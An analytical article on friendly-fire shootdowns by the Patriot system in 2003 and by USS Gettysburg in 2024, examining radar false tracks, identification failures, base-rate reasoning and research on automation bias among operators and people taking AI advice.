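The evidence favours an automatic launch. The Washington Post paraphrases Central Command's summary, but NBC News quotes it directly, and the quoted words describe an order to change the launchers' status. They do not rule out a manual launch, because someone at the battery could still have pressed a button after the status changed. The case for an automatic launch therefore rests on Riggs's sources, CNAS, and CNA, whose account draws on its own 2005 study of combat identification in Iraq.

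The intent of the officer who gave the order is less clear. CNAS suggests that the operator either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, that making it ready amounted to an order to fire. But according to Central Command, the command post believed it had to launch an interceptor quickly. If so, the officer may have wanted a launch but expected it to happen later.

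Those few seconds mattered because the crew could have checked the label. Riggs explains that an operator could press a tab to see more data on a track, including whether its speed was that of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone had looked at this data. CNA also faults the operator for not examining the track before giving the order, and for not monitoring it earlier, when information that the jets were friendly was available. Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for bringing a battery to launch status, but did not publish which ones.

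Standby failed to prevent the second shootdown because it only stopped the system from firing before a person had decided to fire. That person relied on the same label, and nothing forced a check between the order and the launch. An Army briefing on lessons from the war, which Government Executive obtained, gives one reason why nobody had been watching the jets earlier. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot's tactical control officers mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

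### How radars can produce a missile that is not there

A broad classification rule misled the Patriot crew in the Tornado case. That explanation is less obvious here, because a jet flying home does not behave much like a ballistic missile. Another possibility is that the radar data were wrong before the software classified them.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of Patriot, described one way this could happen in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. If a second, similar radar is illuminating the same aircraft, the first radar may pick up the echo of the second radar's pulse and treat it as its own. The delay that gives the distance is then wrong, and a false target, or "ghost", appears beyond the real one:

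distance of ghost beyond aircraft = ½ × (speed of light × delay between pulses + extra distance from the second radar to the aircraft)

Postol uses a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometres. If both radars are equally far from the aircraft, the ghost appears 15 kilometres behind it on the same line of sight. If the aircraft is 15 kilometres from the first radar and 10 kilometres up, the ghost is twice as far away and therefore twice as high, at 20 kilometres. It also appears to cross the sky twice as fast, at 500 metres per second if the aircraft is flying at 250. If the aircraft flies level away from the radar, the ghost loses height, falling to 15 kilometres by the time the aircraft is 30 kilometres away. If the aircraft flies towards the radar, the ghost climbs, so it imitates a missile only in some positions. Postol calculated that in those positions the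 ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range Iraqi missile such as the Al Samoud.

Correlation failures can create false objects without any interference. A radar whose recorded bearing is a degree off will misplace an aircraft 60 kilometres away by about a kilometre. If the computer adds the misplaced report to the original track instead of opening a second one, the aircraft seems to jump, and a jump of a kilometre in one second implies a missile's speed. John Pike, a defence analyst who found the Army's internal report online, told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and confusing the computer. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, had already reported in 1995 that the services used different message formats and different algorithms to match their tracks.

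Riggs's eyewitness account and the Army's report leave little doubt that Patriot produced false tracks in 2003. Something similar probably happened in the 1991 war with Iraq. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* includes a recollection of two hours spent in chemical suits during an alarm that turned out to have started when radar misidentified returning American B-52 bombers as Scuds.

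It is much less certain that a false track caused White's death. CNAS thinks it did. In its account, electromagnetic interference probably created a false missile track, the battery fired at it, and the interceptor's own seeker may have picked up White's jet nearby. CNAS concedes that Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor hit the jet. If Postol's geometry is right, the hit would be less of a coincidence, because an interceptor fired at the false track would fly roughly towards the real aircraft.

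Central Command and CNA instead describe Patriot as misclassifying the jet itself, and two details from other accounts support them. Riggs reports that the command post's display showed the missile and one unknown target. That fits two jets with one mislabelled, whereas two jets and a ghost should have produced three symbols. The batteries also seemed to agree on where the missile was. They would have disagreed in the simplest version of Postol's mechanism, because the radar whose pulse arrives late would place its own ghost in front of the aircraft, not behind it. Neither detail is decisive, because Riggs's sources may have left symbols out and the crews may have been wrong to think they were looking at the same object. Misclassification of a real aircraft seems the better-supported explanation, but it doesn't explain what the radar measured or why the software classified it as a missile.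 The only correlation failure that CNA specifically reports for that night is the missed match with the E-3C's tracks.

### Why two batteries were little better than one

According to Central Command, the matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. The command post has no radar of its own, so it could not independently confirm the batteries' reports. The batteries had the same type of radar, ran the same kind of software and were looking at the same aircraft, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the other. They could also share tracks and labels through the command post. Central Command did not publish enough to show whether the second battery classified the track entirely from its own data.

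The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles during the campaign at about 4,000 to 1. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a battery recognises every real missile but also mislabels one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile. At that ratio, it would mislabel about four friendly flights for every real missile.

| Reports of a missile | Odds |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 to 1 that it is a friend |
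| One battery | 4 to 1 that it is a friend |
| Two batteries that make errors independently | 250 to 1 that it is a missile |
| Two batteries, where the second repeats half of the first one's errors | 2 to 1 that it is a friend |

The second battery's report justifies firing if its errors are independent of the first battery's, but if it repeats half of the first battery's mistakes, the object is still more likely to be friendly than not. The operators seem to have treated the second report as independent.

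The result depends heavily on the starting odds. The 4,000-to-1 ratio covers the whole campaign, and the battalion had been told to expect missile attacks at Karbala. If there were 40 friendly flights for every missile, a single report would make the odds 25 to 1 in favour of a missile. The crews' confidence would have been reasonable, although the second battery would still have added little to it.

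The E-3C could have provided a better check, since it was a separate platform with a different kind of radar and had already reported the jets as friendly. The speed data could have helped too, if they showed a jet's speed. According to Riggs's sources, within minutes of the shootdown the other F/A-18C also changed from an unknown to a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. Alpha's crew had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so they waited to examine the track and did not fire. The next day Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

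## USS Gettysburg, December 2024: friendly jets shown as unknown

Unlike Echo Battery's officers, who had learned to distrust their screens, the sailors on watch aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in December 2024 did not know that their equipment was failing. They mistook two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed close behind its target.

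In both Patriot shootdowns, the software had labelled the aircraft a missile. The Gettysburg's displays showed the jets only as "unknown", and the crew itself concluded that the jets were missiles.

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with three others into mishaps in the same carrier strike group, that of USS Harry S. Truman. The report on the shootdown runs to 152 pages, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four. Much of the public detail comes from reporters at Marine Corps Times, Business Insider and TWZ who read it. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published his own reconstruction in early 2025, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He goes further than the investigators on the software and on who recognised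 the jets, but he does not name his informants, so the details that only he reports are less certain.

### A ship apart from its strike group

The strike group deployed in September 2024 and entered the Red Sea in mid-December to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen. The Gettysburg coordinated the group's air defence. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the ship was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included its air defence equipment. Age alone therefore does not explain its faults.

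Investigators found that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier, and it did not reach the Red Sea until 18 December. The Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the group had worked through a list of tasks and never had the chance to try a different approach when something failed.

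The Gettysburg also took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen, launched on 21 December. Investigators found that sailors in the cruiser's combat information center did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit, and the air and missile defence commander, who is responsible for separating friendly aircraft from attackers, had not fully approved it. According to Eyer, the Gettysburg itself filled that role.

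### The night of the shootdown

The carrier launched its strikes at about 5 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind Yemen), according to Marine Corps Times. Link 16 failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. Meanwhile, the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the reassignment had "surprised" him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

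The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones and had reports of more drones in the air, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The defending jets then received orders to return to the carrier. As they returned, the watch changed in the Gettysburg's combat information center and the ship's helicopter came in to land. Some radio messages during the return went unacknowledged, and the cruiser's crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

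The first of the two jets had been refuelling other aircraft, including the second jet. At 11.25 p.m. its crew were on their way in to land when they saw the cruiser Gettysburg launch an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile. They assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them. The pilot decided they had no other option and pulled the ejection handle. He heard the missile explode after his parachute had opened.

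The second jet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the ship and turn towards them. They lit the afterburners, sent mayday calls and came close to ejecting. The pilot waited a moment longer, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* points out that US Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that the Navy lost.

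### What each identification system was doing

IFF should have identified the jets as friendly, because Super Hornets carry Mode 5. But several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF failed often and in different ways, with old replies staying on the display, Mode 5 replies not appearing, and replies not matching the tracks that the ship shared with others. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an unnamed account that the ship's identification systems failed 11 times a day on average. That figure is poorly sourced, but the intermittent pattern is well attested. Sailors notice when a system stops working completely, but if it works between failures, they keep getting new reasons to trust it.

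Eyer describes a further safeguard in the cruiser's missile system, which automatically challenges the target before any launch and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. If the reply reached the ship but got stuck somewhere in its computers, the fault that kept the crew from seeing that the jet was friendly could also have defeated this safeguard.

Link 16 was a second way to recognise the jets, since each aircraft on the network broadcasts its position and identity. Investigators found that the ship's Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and they listed a problem with the position-and-identity messages among the ship's deficiencies. The three-hour outage that evening ended more than two hours before the first launch, so it alone cannot explain why the jets had no friendly label. Eyer had heard that the lost jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but he also writes that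 the ship's software was delaying such messages. The two faults could look the same in the combat information center, because either would leave the track unidentified.

The third source was Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar and other sensor data from ships and aircraft into one shared picture. NAVSEA, the Navy command that supplies such systems, says CEC shares data live for tracking and for coordinating weapons. According to Eyer, CEC was down that night, the crew knew, and the ship had not reported it. He thinks a working CEC would have removed any chance of the mistake. This seems too strong, because one of the faults watchstanders described was a failure to match IFF replies with CEC tracks. A shared track shows where an aircraft is, but the ship still has to attach the right identity to it.

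The cruiser's main radar, the SPY-1, also had a gap in coverage. The crew shuts down part of it when a helicopter lands so that the beam does not harm the aircraft, and on this night they restored full coverage only shortly before the engagements. Eyer writes that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the landing began. Afterwards, the ship detected the jet again, and an operator reported it as a "Vampire", the term for an incoming hostile missile. This sequence is plausible because a new track carries no history unless the software or an operator matches it with the old one.

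That left the E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar aircraft, overhead. But its radar was also having problems, so the Gettysburg could not count on it to report jets as friendly, as the E-3C had done for Lieutenant White's jet.

Eyer traces much of this to one program, the Command and Decision part of Aegis, which handles the data the crew uses to identify contacts. He says it arrived on the ship with undisclosed faults and persistently delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 positions and reports from the electronic-warfare operators. If he is right, three apparently separate checks could fail together from a single cause. Investigators' published findings do not confirm this mechanism but are consistent with his general account, and Navy officials later acknowledged that IFF software faults affected ships across the fleet.

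### From "unknown" to cruise missile

The jets were labelled "unknown" because the ship's equipment had failed to deliver or match the identification friend or foe (IFF) signals that would have identified them as friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction, but that "multiple data points" should still have shown them that the jets were friendly.

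Investigators attributed the misidentification partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, along with distractions on watch. The crew therefore took a missing IFF reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it resulted from a problem with the ship's own systems.

Some invented figures show how much that changes. Suppose ten friendly jets are in the air for every incoming cruise missile. A missile never replies to a challenge, and one friendly jet in 50 fails to reply because its own transponder is broken.

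| What the ship's IFF display does | Odds on a contact that shows no reply |
|---|---|
| Shows every reply it should | 5 to 1 that it is a missile |
| Loses half of the replies | About 5 to 1 that it is a friend |
| Shows no replies at all | 10 to 1 that it is a friend |

The contact looks the same on the screen in all three cases. If the display is losing half of the replies and the crew thinks it is working, the crew will expect one in six of the contacts it hits to be friendly, when the true figure is about five in six.

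The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed contributed to the error separately from the IFF fault. If the crew expected only one friendly jet for every ten missiles, they would put the odds that a track with no reply was a missile at about 20 to 1, even if they knew their display was losing half of the replies. Telling the new watch about the fault might therefore not have been enough to save the jets, but it would have given someone a reason to ask the carrier whether all its aircraft were back.

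Other circumstances also pushed the crew towards judging the jets to be missiles. They had just been fighting cruise missiles, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the attack had finished. Returning jets fly towards the carrier, which is also the obvious target for an anti-ship missile. The crew might have been able to tell the two apart by speed and height, but the reporters who read the investigation do not give the ship's measurements. Investigators also thought fatigue may have contributed.

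Eyer adds that the group was at "Air Warning Red", meaning it was under attack, and that defending ships in that state must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under such a rule, as under Patriot's weapons free, an "unknown" label is nearly as dangerous to a pilot as a hostile one. The rule also depends on working identification equipment much more than a rule that requires positive evidence of an enemy, because any friendly aircraft the equipment fails to identify becomes a permitted target.

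### Faults that nobody passed on

Early in the deployment, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the equipment that lets the Gettysburg work with other units, with problems in tracking, identification and weapons coordination. Watchstanders also saw the IFF system fail repeatedly, but according to TWZ, the crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command. Marine Corps Times writes that the strike group left a series of IFF breakdowns largely unaddressed.

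These accounts differ slightly on how much the group's staff knew, but they agree that the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it that night. The outgoing watch knew, or should have known, about a fault that the incoming watch did not know about. The admiral's staff relied on the Gettysburg to sort out the air picture but did not clearly understand how poorly it could do so. If Eyer is right about the software, the engineers ashore also knew of faults that they had not disclosed to the ship.

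An IFF fault that the crew does not know about is worse than having no IFF at all, because they still rely on it to tell friend from enemy and so misread a missing reply. If they know about the fault, they can disregard missing replies, call the aircraft by radio, or ask another ship's crew what they see. The Tornado's crew in 2003 had been in a similar position, unaware that their transponder had failed.

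### The calls that could have stopped the shots

Investigators wrote that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to provide "forceful backup". The Navy uses this term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, and continuing until someone acts.

| Cue or call | Source | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator received a valid Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landed | Eyer | Nobody used it to stop the engagement |
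| An operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions | Eyer | The operator reported it by pressing a button, and the software held the message up |
| Someone on the carrier said on the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly | Eyer | She did not repeat it forcefully enough for others to notice |
| The strike group's legal officer saw friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, at 11.25 p.m. | Marine Corps Times | Word spread, but no order followed |
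| A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us" | Marine Corps Times | No order followed for several minutes |
| People called for a cease-fire | TWZ | The Gettysburg's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them |

The investigators' claim about information and time is well supported for the second launch, because by then the first missile had exploded and officers on the carrier had started to see the mistake. The claim is harder to judge for the first launch. The earliest warning reported in Marine Corps Times came in the same minute as the shot, and Eyer is the only source for the three earlier cues in the table. The failure to confirm with the carrier that all the jets had landed is better evidence that the crew could have prevented the first shot, because it does not depend on anyone recognising the jet in the last few seconds.

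The strike group worked under what the Navy calls command by negation. The air defence commander could engage on his own authority, and the admiral or his battle watch captain, the officer who monitors the fighting for him, could cancel any engagement. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan's scale, with a subordinate in the computer's place. The arrangement is fast, but the veto gives no protection if the person holding it notices an error too late or expects others to catch it.

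Nobody vetoed the engagement in time. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes" after the first report of the engagement at 11.25 p.m. Both missiles had left the ship by 11.26, though an order in the first minute might have prevented the second launch. After that, the delay mainly endangered the third aircraft, which the cruiser had also targeted, because no order from higher command protected it while the staff worked out what had happened. The published accounts do not explain why the ship did not fire at it.

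Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He had about a minute at most to recognise a mistake aboard another ship and overrule its captain. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND Corporation, told the outlet that superior officers are still obliged to override an order that could be wrong or dangerous.

### The captain and the software

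Investigators found faults throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's systems, but they placed most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

In the finding quoted by TWZ, they took account of the faulty IFF and Link 16 and of the crew's lack of proficiency, but concluded that the captain could have understood and mitigated both problems. They treated the faults as a reason for him to be more careful. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

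Hodges arguably had enough reason to stop treating the lack of a friendly signal as proof that an aircraft was not friendly, even without knowing which line of code was wrong. Link 16 had been down for three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had failed several times during the deployment. He also knew that the plan for the aircraft had changed, because he had called his superiors about it, and this gave him a particular reason to doubt that they were all back on the carrier.

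The software faults weaken the case against the captain but do not remove it. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and has started training initiatives. If the Navy had not yet worked out how widespread the fault was, it is hard to expect one captain to have understood it. If Eyer is right that nobody had told the crew about the ship's software faults, more of the responsibility lies ashore.

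But more than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had fought in the same campaign, according to the same official, and the Gettysburg's was the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea fighting. A widespread fault can explain why a friendly jet appeared as "unknown", but it cannot by itself explain why this ship fired on two of them within about a minute. The missed planning, the poor handover and the belief that all the aircraft had landed seem to matter more in explaining the firing. The comparison with other ships has limits, since they may not have had the same faults while a helicopter was landing and a wave of jets was returning.

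The Navy's short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of training together, forceful backup and cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. That statement is also hard to reconcile with the investigators' description of the ship's systems as deficient.

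The investigation only partly matched Eyer's prediction that the Navy would blame one captain to avoid awkward questions about everyone else. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and back each other up better.

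Most of what happened to the people involved is secret. Hodges handed over command a little more than a month after the shootdown. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer also says that the Navy did not fire him. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had acted against all the operators involved. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the same official said such measures could range from taking away a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but declined to publish the results.

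## Why crews accept what the system tells them

The Navy's investigators faulted the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems. The Army had made much the same complaint about its Patriot crews twenty years earlier. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

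Boards of inquiry had already examined both of the 2003 shootdowns in detail. Vane wanted to know how Patriot units had reached the point where such losses were almost inevitable, according to Hawley, who worked on the Army Research Laboratory's answer. American units had made 11 engagements in the campaign, destroying nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a fratricide (friendly-fire) rate of 18 per cent. The count seems to leave out the false track that one battery fired at shortly before the Tornado loss, so the share of mistaken shots may have been higher.

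### How Patriot crews came to trust the label

The laboratory's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' papers, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Its explanation begins with Patriot's designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, an approach Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Hardly anyone had worked out what the leftover jobs were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the computer and the crew would be together.

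In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that the engineers had adapted the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. The Army briefly deployed Safeguard, an anti-missile system, in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. In that setting, the Army could accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, yet its automatic mode gave the crew few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

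Hawley and colleagues give two reasons why the work that automation leaves to people suits them badly. There may be too little of it, and even highly motivated observers struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The remaining tasks may also not fit together, so the operator never forms a mental model, a working picture of how the system turns what it detects into what it displays. Without one, an operator has no good way of telling when a label is likely to be wrong.

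Crews were also not trained on the misclassification problem, even though operational tests had revealed it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley, nobody tested this assumption. It was a poor assumption because the crews did not know which mistakes to look for. When test reports recorded human errors, the people running the programme tended to dismiss them as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

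Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made crews less cautious. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war, but none ended in a loss, and the Army was very pleased with the system. The Army's air defence branch taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question". Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

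Training reinforced that belief. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for "rote drills", and Hawley writes that units taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment. Evaluators then tested crews on the same drills. A crew that passed had good reason to think it was ready for combat, although its training had never included a situation that the drills did not cover.

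Finally, the Army put inexperienced people in both shelters where crews make engagement decisions. It had cut crews' experience and training time after 1991, and its personnel system kept moving soldiers to other positions. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that operators of such systems need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and that they rarely stayed in one position long enough.

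The laboratory concluded that all this had led to automation bias, but it put little of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's board, however, recommended a reprimand for the battalion's tactical director in the F/A-18C case for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight.

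Hawley set out the same dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, so the laboratory's account is not just hindsight. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But he also came to the evidence with a theory he had held for 12 years. The account is deliberately broad. It explains why a mistake of this kind was likely, but not why it happened on those two nights, when crews with the same training and habits also fired nine correct shots.

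### What a missile label was worth

Trusting a label is reasonable if the label is usually right. How often it is right depends on the software's error rates and on the base rate, the proportion of real missiles among everything the radar detects. The Defense Science Board based its ratio of about 4,000 to 1 on about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the campaign.

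If the software recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mislabels 1 per cent of friendly aircraft as missiles, it will, on average, correctly label 8.9 of the nine missiles and mislabel 410 friendly flights.

share of missile labels that are right = missiles recognised / (missiles recognised + aircraft mislabelled) = 8.9 / (8.9 + 410) ≈ 2 per cent

This software would be 99 per cent accurate, but 98 per cent of its missile labels would be wrong. The table shows the same calculation for lower error rates.

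| Friendly flights mislabelled | Number of false missile labels | Share of missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Recognising all nine missiles instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change these figures. They depend almost entirely on how often the software mislabels an aircraft as a missile, and that error has to be extremely rare before a crew can rely on the label alone. Even if the software mislabels only 1 aircraft in 10,000, nearly a third of its missile labels are wrong.

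The error rates are invented because the Army has not published the real ones, and the calculation simplifies the campaign. It counts each sortie once, but with some 60 Patriot units in the theatre, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, which gives the software many more chances to make a mistake. However, many flights never came within range of a Patriot radar, and most of those that did were not descending steeply towards one. The software's errors would cluster on a few kinds of flight, so a label on a jet coming in to land would deserve much less trust than the average label.

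The calculation also spreads the missiles evenly over the month, but crews have more reason to trust a label right after a launch warning.

This also simplifies the Tornado's case, because all nine missiles were ballistic and the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with that type of missile. If Iraq fired none, every such label in the campaign was false, however good the software was.

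The combat record provides a rough check on the labels' reliability. Nine of the 11 engagements in the laboratory's count (82 per cent) were correct, but this figure overstates reliability because it leaves out false labels that no crew fired on. Echo Battery's screens alone showed 15 missiles on the day after the F/A-18C loss. If those were friendly aircraft, as Riggs's sources believed, at most nine of 26 missile labels were right, or about a third.

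Crews could not learn from their training that a missile symbol might be false. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks that units were seeing in Kuwait, so in drills a missile symbol nearly always stood for a missile. A soldier who has seen hundreds of correct labels and no false ones will reasonably expect the next one to be correct.

### Students and pilots who follow a wrong prompt

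Psychologists have tested whether people check an automated aid when they can. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. A gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point a hundred times in a little over an hour, and each time the student had to press the right button. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

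| Average result per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Psychologists call the mistakes in the top row errors of omission and those in the second row errors of commission. Over the whole session, the aided students did better than the unaided ones. The 1999 abstract reports that the unaided students outperformed the others, but this was true only for the events at which the aid failed. An aid can therefore raise average performance and still cause mistakes that people would hardly ever make without it, which is roughly what happened with Patriot in 2003.

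The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong and had reliable gauges in front of them, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. This complicates the laboratory's emphasis on "trusting the system without question", because it suggests that crews may follow a system even when they know it is fallible.

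A second experiment tested whether working in pairs would reduce errors. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Teaching students about automation bias did help, reducing the wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59.

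Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the researchers' suggested reasons why people accept what a computer tells them. People prefer to save mental effort. They also try less hard when they share a task, and they seem to treat a computer as a teammate. Finally, they tend to defer to authority, and may think the computer is smarter than they are. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

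Professional training does not stop people from trusting automation too readily. Aviation Today reports that nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators of a fire available. They said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence to act on. In another study, 75 per cent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one.

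In a study of airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing how they had made their decisions were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

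### How Aegis officers decide

None of this research took place in a combat information center. The main source on decisions made there is a set of studies that followed the Vincennes shootdown. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf set out to identify the decisions that anti-air warfare officers on Aegis cruisers make, the strategies they use and the cues they need. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues developed this work in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996).

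Gary Klein, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, is known for the theory that experienced people seldom compare options. They recognise a situation as a familiar type and so know a suitable response. The Aegis research was consistent with this theory. Officers mainly tried to work out what was going on, usually by matching a contact's features to a pattern they knew and sometimes by building a story that would explain those features. Their decision about what the contact was mostly determined how they responded.

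If this is right, a wrong label or spoken report does its damage early. An officer who accepts that a contact is an attacking missile does not then weigh firing against waiting, because recognising an attack already includes the response. Officers rely on recognition because it is fast, and under most conditions it serves them well. However, this research relies on officers' own accounts of past incidents, which may be tidier than what happened, especially if officers remember cues as unreliably as the airline pilots did.

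### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Newer research has used a task closer to air defence, though it has not tested air defence crews. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape, had five practice rounds, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

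After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. The human analyst persuaded more people than the algorithm when both were well tested, but fewer when both were still in testing.

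The main finding is that participants who knew a little about AI changed their answers after AI advice most often, 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those who knew the least and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The measure doesn't fully support the conclusion, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right in practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

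Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the civilians in both sets of figures the paper gives (14 against 23 per cent in its summary tables, and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent in its text).

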